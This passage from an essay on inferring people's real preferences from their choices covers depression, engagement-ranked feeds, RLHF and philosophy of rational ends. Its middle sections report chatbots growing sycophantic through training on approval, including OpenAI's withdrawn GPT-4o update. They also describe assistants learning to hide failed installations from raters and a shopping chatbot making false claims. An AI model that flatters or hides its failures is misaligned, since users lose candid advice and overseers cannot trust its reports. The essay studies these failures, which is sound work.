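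Using this kind of evidence requires assuming that treatment changes how strongly a person's ends move her, but not the ends themselves. But dopamine drugs sometimes cause compulsive gambling in Parkinson's patients who had no such habit before, and few people would say that these patients had always wanted to gamble and had only lacked the motivation. To tell a recovery from a side effect, the observer needs some independent idea of what the patient wants.

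Recovery without a drug raises a related difficulty. Valton and colleagues found that people who had recovered from depression were still less inclined to accept offers. They suggest this reluctance may be a trait that makes people prone to depression, or a lasting effect of the illness. If a woman has been reluctant to exert herself before, during and after her depression, an observer could also say that she likes an easy life.

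### Pleasure and what patients say

The observer could also see how the father reacts if a friend drives him to the concert. If he enjoys it, his absence from earlier concerts looks more like a failure of motivation than a lack of interest. This inference assumes that enjoying something is a sign of having wanted it. Hume's view that desire often comes before enjoyment supports this assumption in the father's case. But people enjoy things they do not care about, such as a sweet taste, and can care about things that bring them little pleasure, such as visiting a difficult relative.

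Enjoyment also does not rule out a mistaken belief. If the father stayed at home because he wrongly expected to feel nothing at the concert, his motivation may have matched his expectations. The observer would have to ask him beforehand how much he expected to enjoy it. If he correctly predicted that he would be moved and still could not get up, weak motivation is the better explanation.

The father's own account is the most direct evidence that he cares, and Stocker's argument relies on taking such accounts seriously. But Le Heron and colleagues note that apathetic patients often say they "can't be bothered", which could describe either weak motivation or indifference. A patient may also say that his family matters to him because it once did, or because he would be ashamed to say anything else. Depression can also distort reports in the other direction, by making someone believe that he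 never really loved anyone.

Questionnaires do not resolve this, because their scores do not relate consistently to behaviour in the effort tasks. Healthy participants with lower mood responded less to rewards in Valton and colleagues' first study but more in their second. Costello and colleagues found that people with more severe anhedonia responded less to rewards, even after allowing for other symptoms of depression, but the analysis was exploratory and the result was barely significant.

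An observer could combine these kinds of evidence using behavioural activation, a therapy for depression in which patients schedule activities in advance and follow the schedule whatever they feel like doing at the time. If the father puts his daughter's next concert in his diary, goes because it is there, is glad he went and asks for the date of the one after, it is hard to argue that he never cared. If he goes to several and remains indifferent, the observer still cannot tell whether he has stopped caring about her music or his depression has left him unable to feel that he cares.

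## Feeds and chatbots that learn from clicks and ratings

The depressed father's choices may make him seem to care less than he does. Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots risk the opposite error, because they treat a click, a long visit or a thumbs-up as a sign that someone wants more of the same. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. This is a form of revealed preference, but people can spend two minutes on a tweet because it makes them angry.

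### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The second list shows what users would have seen from their choice of accounts alone, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets however Twitter ranks them. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

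Users valued the tweets picked by Twitter's engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations more than the most recent tweets, and they valued its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the most recent tweets first. The time people spent suggests that they preferred the engagement ranking, but users did not report preferring the political tweets it showed them.

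Those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Across all topics, the engagement ranking favoured tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents, and participants felt worse about those opponents after reading the tweets it chose.

These answers are imperfect evidence too. A participant may enjoy an angry tweet but be too embarrassed to ask for more, and judging tweets one at a time in a survey differs from scrolling through a feed. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. But the study does show that what people spend time on can differ from what they say they want.

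The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by re-ranking each person's twenty or so tweets according to her answers and keeping the top ten. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's feed did, but about as much towards the other side. Some people apparently want to see their opponents insulted even when they stop to think about it.

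When the researchers broke ties between equally valued tweets based on whether they were hostile, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. That version relies on a judgement about hostility that the users did not make. Nobody used either feed, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement.

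### Longer visits for better or worse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the crisps, and the host wonders whether to refill the bowl. The guest may love crisps, or she may hope someone takes them away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could be more confident that she would want it refilled.

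In their model, a user reads one item after another. After each item, there is a probability p that she moves on to the next one by impulse. They call p the "moreishness" of the content. Otherwise she considers whether she wants to continue. Each item is worth v to her on average while she is still interested, and after each item there is a probability q that her interest lasts. Reading an item also costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. If she visits at all, then on average:

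number of items read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she reads while interested, and the second covers those she reads on impulse after she has had enough. Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interests her for longer | 6/7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
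| More moreish | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Even more moreish | 4/5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

The two feeds in the middle rows keep her reading for equally long, but one makes her better off than the original and the other makes her worse off. A platform that sees only the length of her visits cannot tell which change it has made. With the last feed, she would read eight items and lose 0.5 overall, so she stays away. If a platform keeps increasing p, her visits get longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value that produces the longest visits leaves her with no net benefit. This can happen even if the platform's only goal is to make her happy.

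Content that is harder to stop watching (higher p) can also be more worthwhile (higher v). A gripping documentary, for example, may have a higher p and a higher v than a dull one.

The model is theoretical and makes the normative assumption that the user's considered preferences are her real ones. It also assumes that she thinks before opening the app, so a return visit shows that she expects to benefit. But people also open apps out of habit, as the phone experiment suggests, so their return visits are weaker evidence of this.

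### How a chatbot learns from comparisons

Unlike a feed, which selects from what other people have written, a chatbot writes its own answers, so training it on users' approval can change what it tells them. Chatbot developers rely less on inverse reinforcement learning than on asking people which of two answers is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

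1. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. They adjust it until the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible, usually by assuming that the probability of choosing the first answer is 1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)). This is the noisy choice formula with a rationality coefficient of 1.
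3. They train the chatbot to give answers with high scores without moving too far from how it answered before.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that these steps can turn a slight bias among raters into a strong one in the chatbot. Sycophancy here means affirming what a user believes even when it is false or unwise. If the third step works perfectly, then

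new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(λ · r)

where λ measures how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a user says something false, and the untrained chatbot is equally likely to agree or to correct her. If raters prefer agreement in 60 per cent of comparisons, it scores about 0.41 more than correction. With a λ of 1, the trained chatbot will agree 60 per cent of the time, but with a λ of 5 it will agree 88 per cent of the time. Training has less effect if the chatbot rarely agreed to begin with. With a λ of 5, a chatbot that agreed 1 per cent of the time will agree about 7 per cent of the time.

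There is some evidence of such a bias. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user, and that this predicted whether training would make a chatbot more sycophantic.

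One proposal is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the score, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before training. This could limit the harm, but it does not explain why raters prefer agreement.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

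*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives more detail. The company already scored answers during training for correctness, helpfulness and safety, among other things. The GPT‑4o update added a score based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

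Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. The results of its standard tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users over these testers and later called this "the wrong call".

Users' approval therefore influenced both how OpenAI trained the model and whether the company released it. If people approve of flattery, a trial that measures approval will not detect that training on approval has made a chatbot more flattering.

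### Did users enjoy the flattery or believe it?

Neither of OpenAI's accounts explains why people approved of these answers. Suppose a woman tells the chatbot she plans to leave her job and sell candles. It calls the plan brilliant, and she gives the answer a thumbs-up.

A user who gives a high rating to a chatbot's flattering answer about her plan may know that she is being flattered and enjoy it. In that case, her rating accurately reflects what she wanted, and a company that stops the flattery is overruling her. Or she may think that the chatbot has assessed her plan and found it sound. Then she wants good advice, and she approved of the answer because she mistakenly believed she was getting it.

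To test this, one could tell her that the chatbot praises almost every plan, show her the problems with hers and ask her to rate the answer again. If she withdraws her approval, it probably depended on a mistaken belief. But the two explanations overlap, because most people enjoy praise only if they think it is sincere. If she stops enjoying the compliment after learning that everyone gets one, she wanted a good plan, and the praise pleased her as a sign that she had one.

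She may also enjoy flattery at the time but wish she used a more candid chatbot, like the guest who keeps eating crisps and hopes the host will remove them. OpenAI said in its first account that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't report a test of this change when announcing it. The change might help her, though less so if she never finds out that her plan was bad, since she could remain satisfied for years.

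According to OpenAI, the people in the trial liked the new version, but within two days of the full release the company had decided from early usage, user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. People's approval may have faded as they noticed the flattery, but this does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the wider public may have reacted differently from the people in the trial.

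### Raters who see only part of what happened

False beliefs are easier to study when raters cannot see everything a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an assistant that installs software and shows the user a log. The assistant can switch off error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed.

Suppose a rater scores a failed installation at −5 and a skipped one at 0. When the log has no record of the installation, she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the assistant failed and hid the error, and a nine in ten chance that it did not try. She therefore scores that log at −0.5, but she scores a log that includes the error at −5. Training on her ratings will teach the assistant to hide its failures, although she never wanted that.

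If a successful installation also leaves no trace, a suspicious rater may assume that the assistant skipped it. The assistant will then learn to print a long log that she does not want to read, because this is the only way to convince her.

Lang and colleagues call these problems deceptive inflation and overjustification. They prove that if the behaviour that gets the highest ratings is not the best behaviour, at least one of the two must be present. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

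Developers might be able to correct for this if they knew what raters believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because they thought it had grasped the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat the reward as approval of grasping.

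However, even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs may not be enough to infer what they want. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, and the rater thinks both equally likely. If she values success at 6 in either case, she will score the log at 6. She would give the same score if she valued success at 2 with the messages on and 10 with them off. A system that inferred the second set of values would conclude that she wants it to hide errors. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity arises in some tasks but not others.

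They tested the correction on four versions of the software examples with a simulated rater. Taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three of them, whereas ordinary training did so in none. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine the right answer.

Lang and Forré's work is purely theoretical. They acknowledge that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly, and suggest using large AI models to represent a wide enough range of possible beliefs. A developer applying either method to the woman with the candles would first need to know whether she believed the praise, which her thumbs-up does not show.

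### Judging a decision or its result

Developers may misinterpret a rater's choices even when the rater sees everything. They usually assume that raters comparing short clips of behaviour prefer the clip with the greater total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people also consider whether the behaviour was a good decision.

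In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car suffers any damage during its clip, yet most people would say that it was driven better. Knox and colleagues represent this judgement by calculating the regret for each clip. When actions have predictable results:

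regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end)

Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash has a reward of −100, and a car out of danger can expect a reward of 0. The first car could have stayed safe but is now certain to crash, so its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100. The second car could not have avoided the scrape, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. A rater who judges by regret will prefer the second clip, while one who counts only the reward within each clip will prefer the first.

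Whether raters judge results or decisions affects how much developers can learn from their comparisons. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10, and declining it brings 0. A perfectly consistent rater who judges results will rank winning above declining and declining above losing. She would give the same ranking if the prize were only 9, which would make the gamble a bad one, so developers cannot tell from her comparisons whether she would want a system to take it. A rater who judges decisions would approve of taking the gamble for 11 and disapprove of taking it for 9, whether it won or lost.

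A rater's choices can also fail to show what a robot should do in tasks that can end early. A delivery robot that loses 1 point per step should hurry to its destination, while one that gains 1 point per step should keep moving and never arrive. A rater who compares the total points of two equally long clips will make the same choices in both cases, because adding 2 points to every step raises both totals by the same amount. Single-step comparisons, which developers commonly use for chatbots, also cannot show how much she discounts later rewards.

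Knox and colleagues prove that these gaps disappear if people judge by regret. Unlimited comparisons would then identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The proof assumes that raters know which behaviour is best, so it does not apply when they have been misled.

To see how real people judge, the researchers taught participants to steer a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. They then collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted these comparisons better than total reward did, with an average error of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. Rewards inferred using regret also led to nearly perfect routes more often when there were few comparisons to learn from, though both methods did well with many.

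This is good evidence that people consider more than the reward in a clip. But the participants had been told what to value, so the experiment tested how they express a known goal. Most people who rate a chatbot get no such instructions.

### Rating advice after seeing where it leads

Another way to correct for a rater's false belief is to delay the rating until she has learned the truth. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot falsely says that two of the available sets have it. She will probably be pleased with the advice if she rates it at the end of the conversation, but not if she rates it after the television arrives and she finds that it lacks 8K.

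The researchers scored the real benefit to customers as 0 if they bought nothing, −1 if they bought something that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 if they made a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero. When they instead showed the judge a simulated outcome of each purchase before asking for a rating, both measures rose. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so the chatbot could not improve its ratings by raising false hopes.

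During training, language models played the customers and the judge and simulated the outcomes. The researchers found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice about university courses. In their online study, real users made better choices with the chatbot trained on delayed ratings and were more satisfied with it. The method is therefore better tested than modelling raters' beliefs, but only for decisions whose results are easy to check.

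Delayed ratings can also reward luck. If someone bets her savings on a chatbot's advice and wins, she may praise advice that was reckless. Simulating many possible outcomes reduces this problem, because she will lose in most of them. But several years of running a candle business are harder to simulate than a bet.

A delay also might not change the rating of someone who wanted encouragement for its own sake. Two years later, with the business closed, the woman might say she is still glad the chatbot told her to try. She may have valued the encouragement all along, or come to value it because she cannot undo what she did.

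## The man who counts blades of grass

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes an end that is much harder to understand than wanting encouragement for its own sake. He imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Suppose he has no false beliefs about grass or about the other ways he could spend his time, and always does what he plans. Then neither a mistaken belief nor weak motivation can explain his behaviour. An observer could conclude that he wants to count grass for its own sake, or could suspect that wanting this above everything else is itself an error.

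### A rational plan with grass at its centre

In Rawls's theory, a person's good depends on which plan of life is rational for him. The rational plan is the one he would choose, from those that fit the principles of rational choice, if he knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully about the consequences. The principles leave his aims up to him, but tell him to use effective means, to prefer a plan that achieves everything another would and something more, and to prefer the plan more likely to succeed.

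Rawls therefore accepts that counting grass is good for this man. He admits that we would be surprised to meet such a person and would try other explanations first. Perhaps the man is neurotic, acquired an aversion to company early in life, and counts grass to avoid dealing with people. But Rawls holds that if the man by nature enjoys counting and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him, a rational plan for him will centre on counting.

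An observer could test the neurotic explanation by offering the man a quiet room without a lawn. If he counts grass only to avoid people, the room should suit him at least as well as the park. If he keeps going back to the grass, or happily counts with a friend beside him, he wants more than solitude. Even if the neurotic explanation is right, he may not be mistaken, since counting may be an effective way to avoid company he dreads. He is mistaken only if the dread rests on a false belief, such as that everyone he meets will mock him.

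Rawls's assumption that nobody can change the man may matter less than it seems. Rawls thinks people generally enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy an activity more as it becomes more complex, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. He also thinks a long-term plan should develop wider interests where possible, including ones the person does not yet have. The grass counter might object that he misses nothing by never acquiring a taste for chess.

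Rawls has two replies to this kind of objection, but neither works well against the grass counter. The first is that people with wider plans tend to achieve a larger proportion of their aims. But Rawls makes an exception for someone whose narrower aims are already secure, as the grass counter's are, since he has plenty of grass to count. The second is that people have a higher-order desire for wider plans, but this relies on the Aristotelian Principle, which does not seem to hold for the grass counter. So even if a treatment could interest him in chess, Rawls gives him little reason to take it.

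Other philosophers think such a life would be poor however much the man enjoyed it. According to objective list theories of welfare, things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them, so the grass counter is missing a great deal. But someone who holds this view can still accept that the man ultimately wants to count grass, so an observer can find out what he ultimately wants without deciding whether it is good for him.

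### Hume and the scratched finger

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume calls a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or is pursued by ineffective means. Neither is true of the man who counts blades of grass, so for Hume his aim is no more contrary to reason than preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. In the same passage, Hume says it would not be contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. One preference is extremely selfish and the other extremely generous, so Hume is not recommending either. He thought moral disapproval came from sentiment, so he could condemn someone for preferring the world's destruction without accusing them of bad reasoning.

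Bernheim and colleagues reach a similar position in their work on improvable choices. They ask what evidence could prove that someone who understood a decision perfectly, and optimized, should have pursued a different objective. For example, a critic might claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to health. The critic could show that people care about their health but do not consider it when buying a drink, that they have false beliefs about the risks, or that they misunderstand how those risks affect the length and quality of their lives. Each of these would be evidence that people misunderstand the choice. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the critic has no further facts to offer.

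This claim is weaker than Hume's. Hume thinks a passion does not represent anything and so cannot be true or false, which leaves nothing to prove. Bernheim and colleagues doubt only that anyone could prove that a person had the wrong objective. Evidence that falls short of proof may still be useful. For example, a phone user's repeated complaints about her evenings suggest that she is not pursuing what matters to her, even if she knows exactly how she spends them.

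Piper (1988), in *Hume on Rational Final Ends*, argues that Hume's position has unacceptable consequences. She adds two examples to Rawls's grass counter: the billionaire Howard Hughes, who spent his last years drugged in a dark, dirty room watching old films, and someone who spends the evenings howling at the moon. She thinks these ends are plainly irrational, but that Hume cannot explain why if reason only finds means. Some scholars defend Hume by looking for a standard of rational ends in his remarks on calm passions, or on taking a "steady and general view" that corrects personal bias. Piper examines the texts and concludes that he had no such standard.

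A follower of Hume could reply that we call these lives irrational because we suspect that their descriptions leave something out. Hughes's drug use, for instance, makes us doubt that he would have chosen to live this way with a clear head. If we assume that he understood his situation and would have chosen it at any time in his life, it is less obvious that he was irrational, though his life is still very sad.

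Piper reads Hume as an instrumentalist, someone who thinks that acting rationally is pursuing one's ends efficiently, whatever they are. Robert Sugden rejects this reading in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory* (2006), arguing that Hume does not call actions rational or irrational at all. On Sugden's reading, desires are feelings that move people to act, not claims about the world, so the rules of consistency for beliefs do not apply to them.

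Hume does not call it irrational to prefer an acknowledged lesser good, which supports Sugden. An instrumentalist who expects people to get as much as possible of what they want would call that preference irrational. Piper and Sugden agree that Hume has no rational standard for ultimate ends but disagree about whether he has one for actions. If Sugden is right, Hume cannot help an economist who wants to correct people's inconsistent preferences in the name of reason, or an observer who wants to call weak motivation irrational.

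### Agony on a Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a preference that seems harder to defend than counting grass. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would rather have an agonizing operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows the agony will be his, that it will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will mind it when it comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain.

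An observer who saw only the man's hospital appointments would probably suspect that he held a false belief, for example that the best anaesthetist works on Tuesdays. The observer could tell him that the same staff work every day and see whether he rebooks. If the man keeps the appointment, knowing what it will be like, this explanation fails.

The philosopher Sharon Street replied to Parfit in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which the philosopher Richard Chappell summarizes in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street points out that if the man starts to care about Tuesday's pain when midnight comes, he will try on Tuesday to escape the agony he arranged on Monday. It is almost as though a different person took over his body once a week, so we may be objecting to how he treats that person rather than to his reasoning.

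Street then imagines a more consistent man, Indy, who does not care about Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Every week a psychological change leaves him detached from pain, like a monk who walks calmly over hot coals. Described this way, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

Chappell objects that Indy does not really suffer on Tuesdays, so he may care about suffering just as other people do. To find out, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday, both produced by a machine that can create any experience. On Tuesday the machine would, if necessary, make him believe it was Wednesday so that he could not detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is not indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's original man.

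Chappell's test separates two ends that usually lead Indy to the same choice, much as the quiet room does for the grass counter, but it doesn't settle whether choosing Tuesday would be irrational. Street's broader view is that a person's reasons depend on what follows from his own values, so she could call the choice bizarre but deny that it is a mistake. Chappell relies on the intuition that it must be a mistake. Parfit wanted such cases to count against subjectivism, the view that people's reasons depend on their desires or attitudes. Shemmer writes in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* that Parfit thought one of subjectivism's main weaknesses was its inability to account for our intuitions about future reasons.

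In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) found other attitudes to time much harder to criticize. He describes Proximus, who cares more about his near future simply because it is near. Proximus often postpones a pain although he knows this will make it much worse. He thinks clearly and doesn't regret his attitude. The best objection to this attitude is that a pain hurts just as much whenever it comes. But a person who is concerned only with his own interests cannot use this objection, because a pain also hurts just as much whoever feels it. Such a person cares more about a pain because it is his own, so Proximus can ask why he may not care more about a pain because it is near.

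The claim that timing never matters is also hard to maintain. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital and not knowing which of two patients he is. One had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday and has been made to forget it, while the other will have one hour of painful surgery later today. Most people would hope to be the first patient, even though he suffers ten times as long. If it is reasonable to care less about pain because it is past, we need a reason other than the irrelevance of timing to say that Proximus should not care less about pain because it is distant.

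*Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable* offers a different solution. It denies that we can call a preference for past pain over future pain either rational or irrational, and Hume would probably have agreed.

Proximus has no regrets, which is what matters to an observer. Alice, who left her route to the café to get donuts, also gives extra weight to whatever is near, and the model that inferred her tastes treated this as a bias. Proximus could take the same route and stand by it afterwards, and the model would then attribute to him a preference for the café that he would not accept as his own.

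### Does taking the means require a norm?

Even if reason cannot criticize people's ultimate ends, most people think it can criticize someone for failing to pursue them. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that it can do this only if it can also criticize ends. One of her examples is a man in his thirties who needs a course of injections to live past fifty, but refuses them because he is terrified of them. We want to say that he is failing to take the means to his end. But if his end is whatever he most strongly desires at the time, then his end is to avoid the injections, and he achieves it. On that definition, nobody could ever fail to pursue their ends.

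To criticize him, we have to say that living past fifty is still his end even though a different desire moved him. Korsgaard concludes that the rule "take the means to your ends" can bind a person only if something more than his having a desire gives his ends authority over him.

When we call someone's motivation weak because an end moves him less than his own valuation warrants, we apply a standard that his behaviour cannot supply. Korsgaard's argument has less force against the grass counter, who is committed to counting and does whatever it requires. A follower of Hume could also accept a minimal rule that people should either take the means to an end or give the end up. Under this rule, the man who refuses injections would be at fault only if he still intended to live past fifty, and the rule would give no grounds for objecting to counting grass.

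### Deciding what an end involves

Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson argued that people can also reason about ends by making them more specific. A woman who wants a good holiday cannot look for the best means to it until she knows what a good holiday would be. She has to decide whether she wants rest, adventure or time with her family, and her reasons for choosing among these are not only about cause and effect.

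Rawls allows for this kind of reasoning. He considers a traveller choosing between Rome and Paris. If she can do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and more, she should go to Paris. But often each city offers something the other lacks, and then she must find another principle or analyse her aims further.

The grass counter may also have to decide what he ultimately wants. Suppose someone offers him a machine that counts a whole lawn in seconds. He should be delighted if he wants to know how many blades there are, but the machine is useless to him if he wants to do the counting. He may never have considered which he wants, because until now he could learn the number only by counting. His answer would then be a decision, and the observer would be wrong to treat it as evidence of a preference he had all along.

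It is less clear what makes one way of specifying an end better than another. Richardson says it should fit the person's other ends, any of which she may revise in turn. The woman might reject a mountaineering holiday because it would leave her no time with her children. A follower of Hume could accept this and attribute her decision to her concern for her children. The method is also of little help to a man with only one pleasure, since he has few other ends that could count against it.

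### Wanting only what one can get

The grass counter's history could give an observer another reason for doubt. Suppose he grew up locked in a house with a walled lawn and nothing else to do. His wish to count grass might then be what the philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called an adaptive preference, a want that someone has unconsciously adjusted to what they can get. The book's title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox adopts a false belief, whereas someone with an adaptive preference may know that the grapes are sweet and no longer want them.

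Elster distinguishes this process from deliberate changes of character, as when a Stoic trains himself to want less, and from learning, as when someone tries living in a city and finds she hates it. He suggests that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when people's options improve, whereas a preference based on experience should last. We could therefore open the gate and see whether the man still counts grass a few years later. If he stops, his preference probably depended on his confinement. If he continues, he may have liked counting all along, or the habit may now be too strong to change.

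Amartya Sen used similar cases to criticize economists who measure welfare by desires or satisfaction. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and not to want what they have no hope of getting. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, but fewer than 3 per cent of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. The answers are about health rather than preferences, but they show how far people's standards can adjust to their circumstances.

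In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum argues that a government cannot rely on what people want to judge whether they are treated fairly. She describes Jayamma, who had spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. Women there earned less than men and were never promoted, but Jayamma did not protest because she thought this was how things were. Nussbaum proposes a list of things that everyone should be able to do, such as living in good health and taking part in politics. Since the list concerns opportunities, the grass counter could still spend his days counting grass, provided he was able to do something else.

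Critics worry that outsiders will be too quick to call a preference adaptive. Uma Narayan argues that women who comply with restrictive customs are often making the best bargain they can, and know exactly what they dislike about it. A woman who does not ask for higher wages because she expects to be fired for it still wants the money. An observer could find this out by asking her in private, or by protecting her from dismissal and seeing whether she then asks for a raise.

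If a person's wants really have adapted to her circumstances, they are still her wants. Someone who has stopped hoping for a better job may sincerely say she does not want one. Her history gives us a reason to doubt that having what she wants makes her well off, but much less reason to doubt what she says she wants. The same is true of people who adapt in ways most of us admire, such as a pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching.

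### Understanding a treatment and refusing it

Illness can also affect what a person values. Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart studied this in patients with anorexia nervosa and published their first results in 2003. They wanted to know whether the patients had the capacity to make their own decision to refuse treatment. They interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and used a standard assessment of how well patients understand information about a treatment, apply it to their own situation, reason about it and express a choice.

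The patients generally did well on the assessment, but in the interviews some described difficulties it was not designed to detect. They understood the facts about their illness and its risks, including death, but said the illness had changed how much those facts mattered to them. Tan and colleagues called the values that resulted from the disorder "pathological values" and suggested that they could impair a patient's capacity even when her understanding was good.

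This case is difficult for anyone who looks only for false beliefs. By Bernheim and colleagues' standard, an observer has no proof of error if the patient understands the consequences and weighs them by her present values. But Tan and colleagues ask whether those values are her own or symptoms of her illness. The law in England and Wales allows for this concern, because to have decision-making capacity a person must be able to "use or weigh" the relevant information as well as understand it.

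Doctors could call any value they disagree with pathological, and then treat a refusal as proof of incapacity. To avoid this, they need evidence that does not depend on the refusal, such as whether the value appeared with the illness, whether it fades as the patient recovers, and whether she rejects it when she is well. Even this evidence needs interpretation, since people's values also change for other reasons, particularly when they are young. Ten interviews can show that good understanding and altered values occur together, but not how often, or which patients lack capacity.

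### Are welfare economists hidden objectivists?

Nussbaum openly uses a standard that doesn't depend on what people want. *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics* (Kolmar, 2026) argues that economists who infer welfare from choices also rely on such standards but don't acknowledge them. Revealed preference is appealing because it seems to let economists judge how well people's lives are going without deciding what those people should value. Kolmar calls this value neutrality and argues that it is impossible.

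He lists several points at which choices fail to determine welfare, including how the economist divides up the options, what the person's preferences are about, what rule she chooses by, and how satisfying a preference affects her experience. Some of these problems came up earlier with Joe's lunches and the woman who always takes cake. Kolmar adds that people often don't know from experience what a new option would be like. The grass counter has never enjoyed anything else, so we may learn little from his choices about what a different life would be worth to him.

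Kolmar claims that an economist can fill these gaps only by making assumptions about what people ought to care about and what counts towards their welfare. He concludes that revealed preference theory, including the versions behavioural economists use, is objectivist in practice, by which he means that it depends on claims about what is basically good for a person whatever her own attitudes are.

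Kolmar is right that choices alone do not determine welfare, but an economist can often infer it by adding an assumption about the person's own attitudes. When Carolyn treats a slice of cake as the same dish wherever it is placed, she assumes that Joe does not care about its position. She can ask him, and if he says he does care, she can drop the assumption. An objectivist assumption would be that position cannot matter to his welfare, whatever he says.

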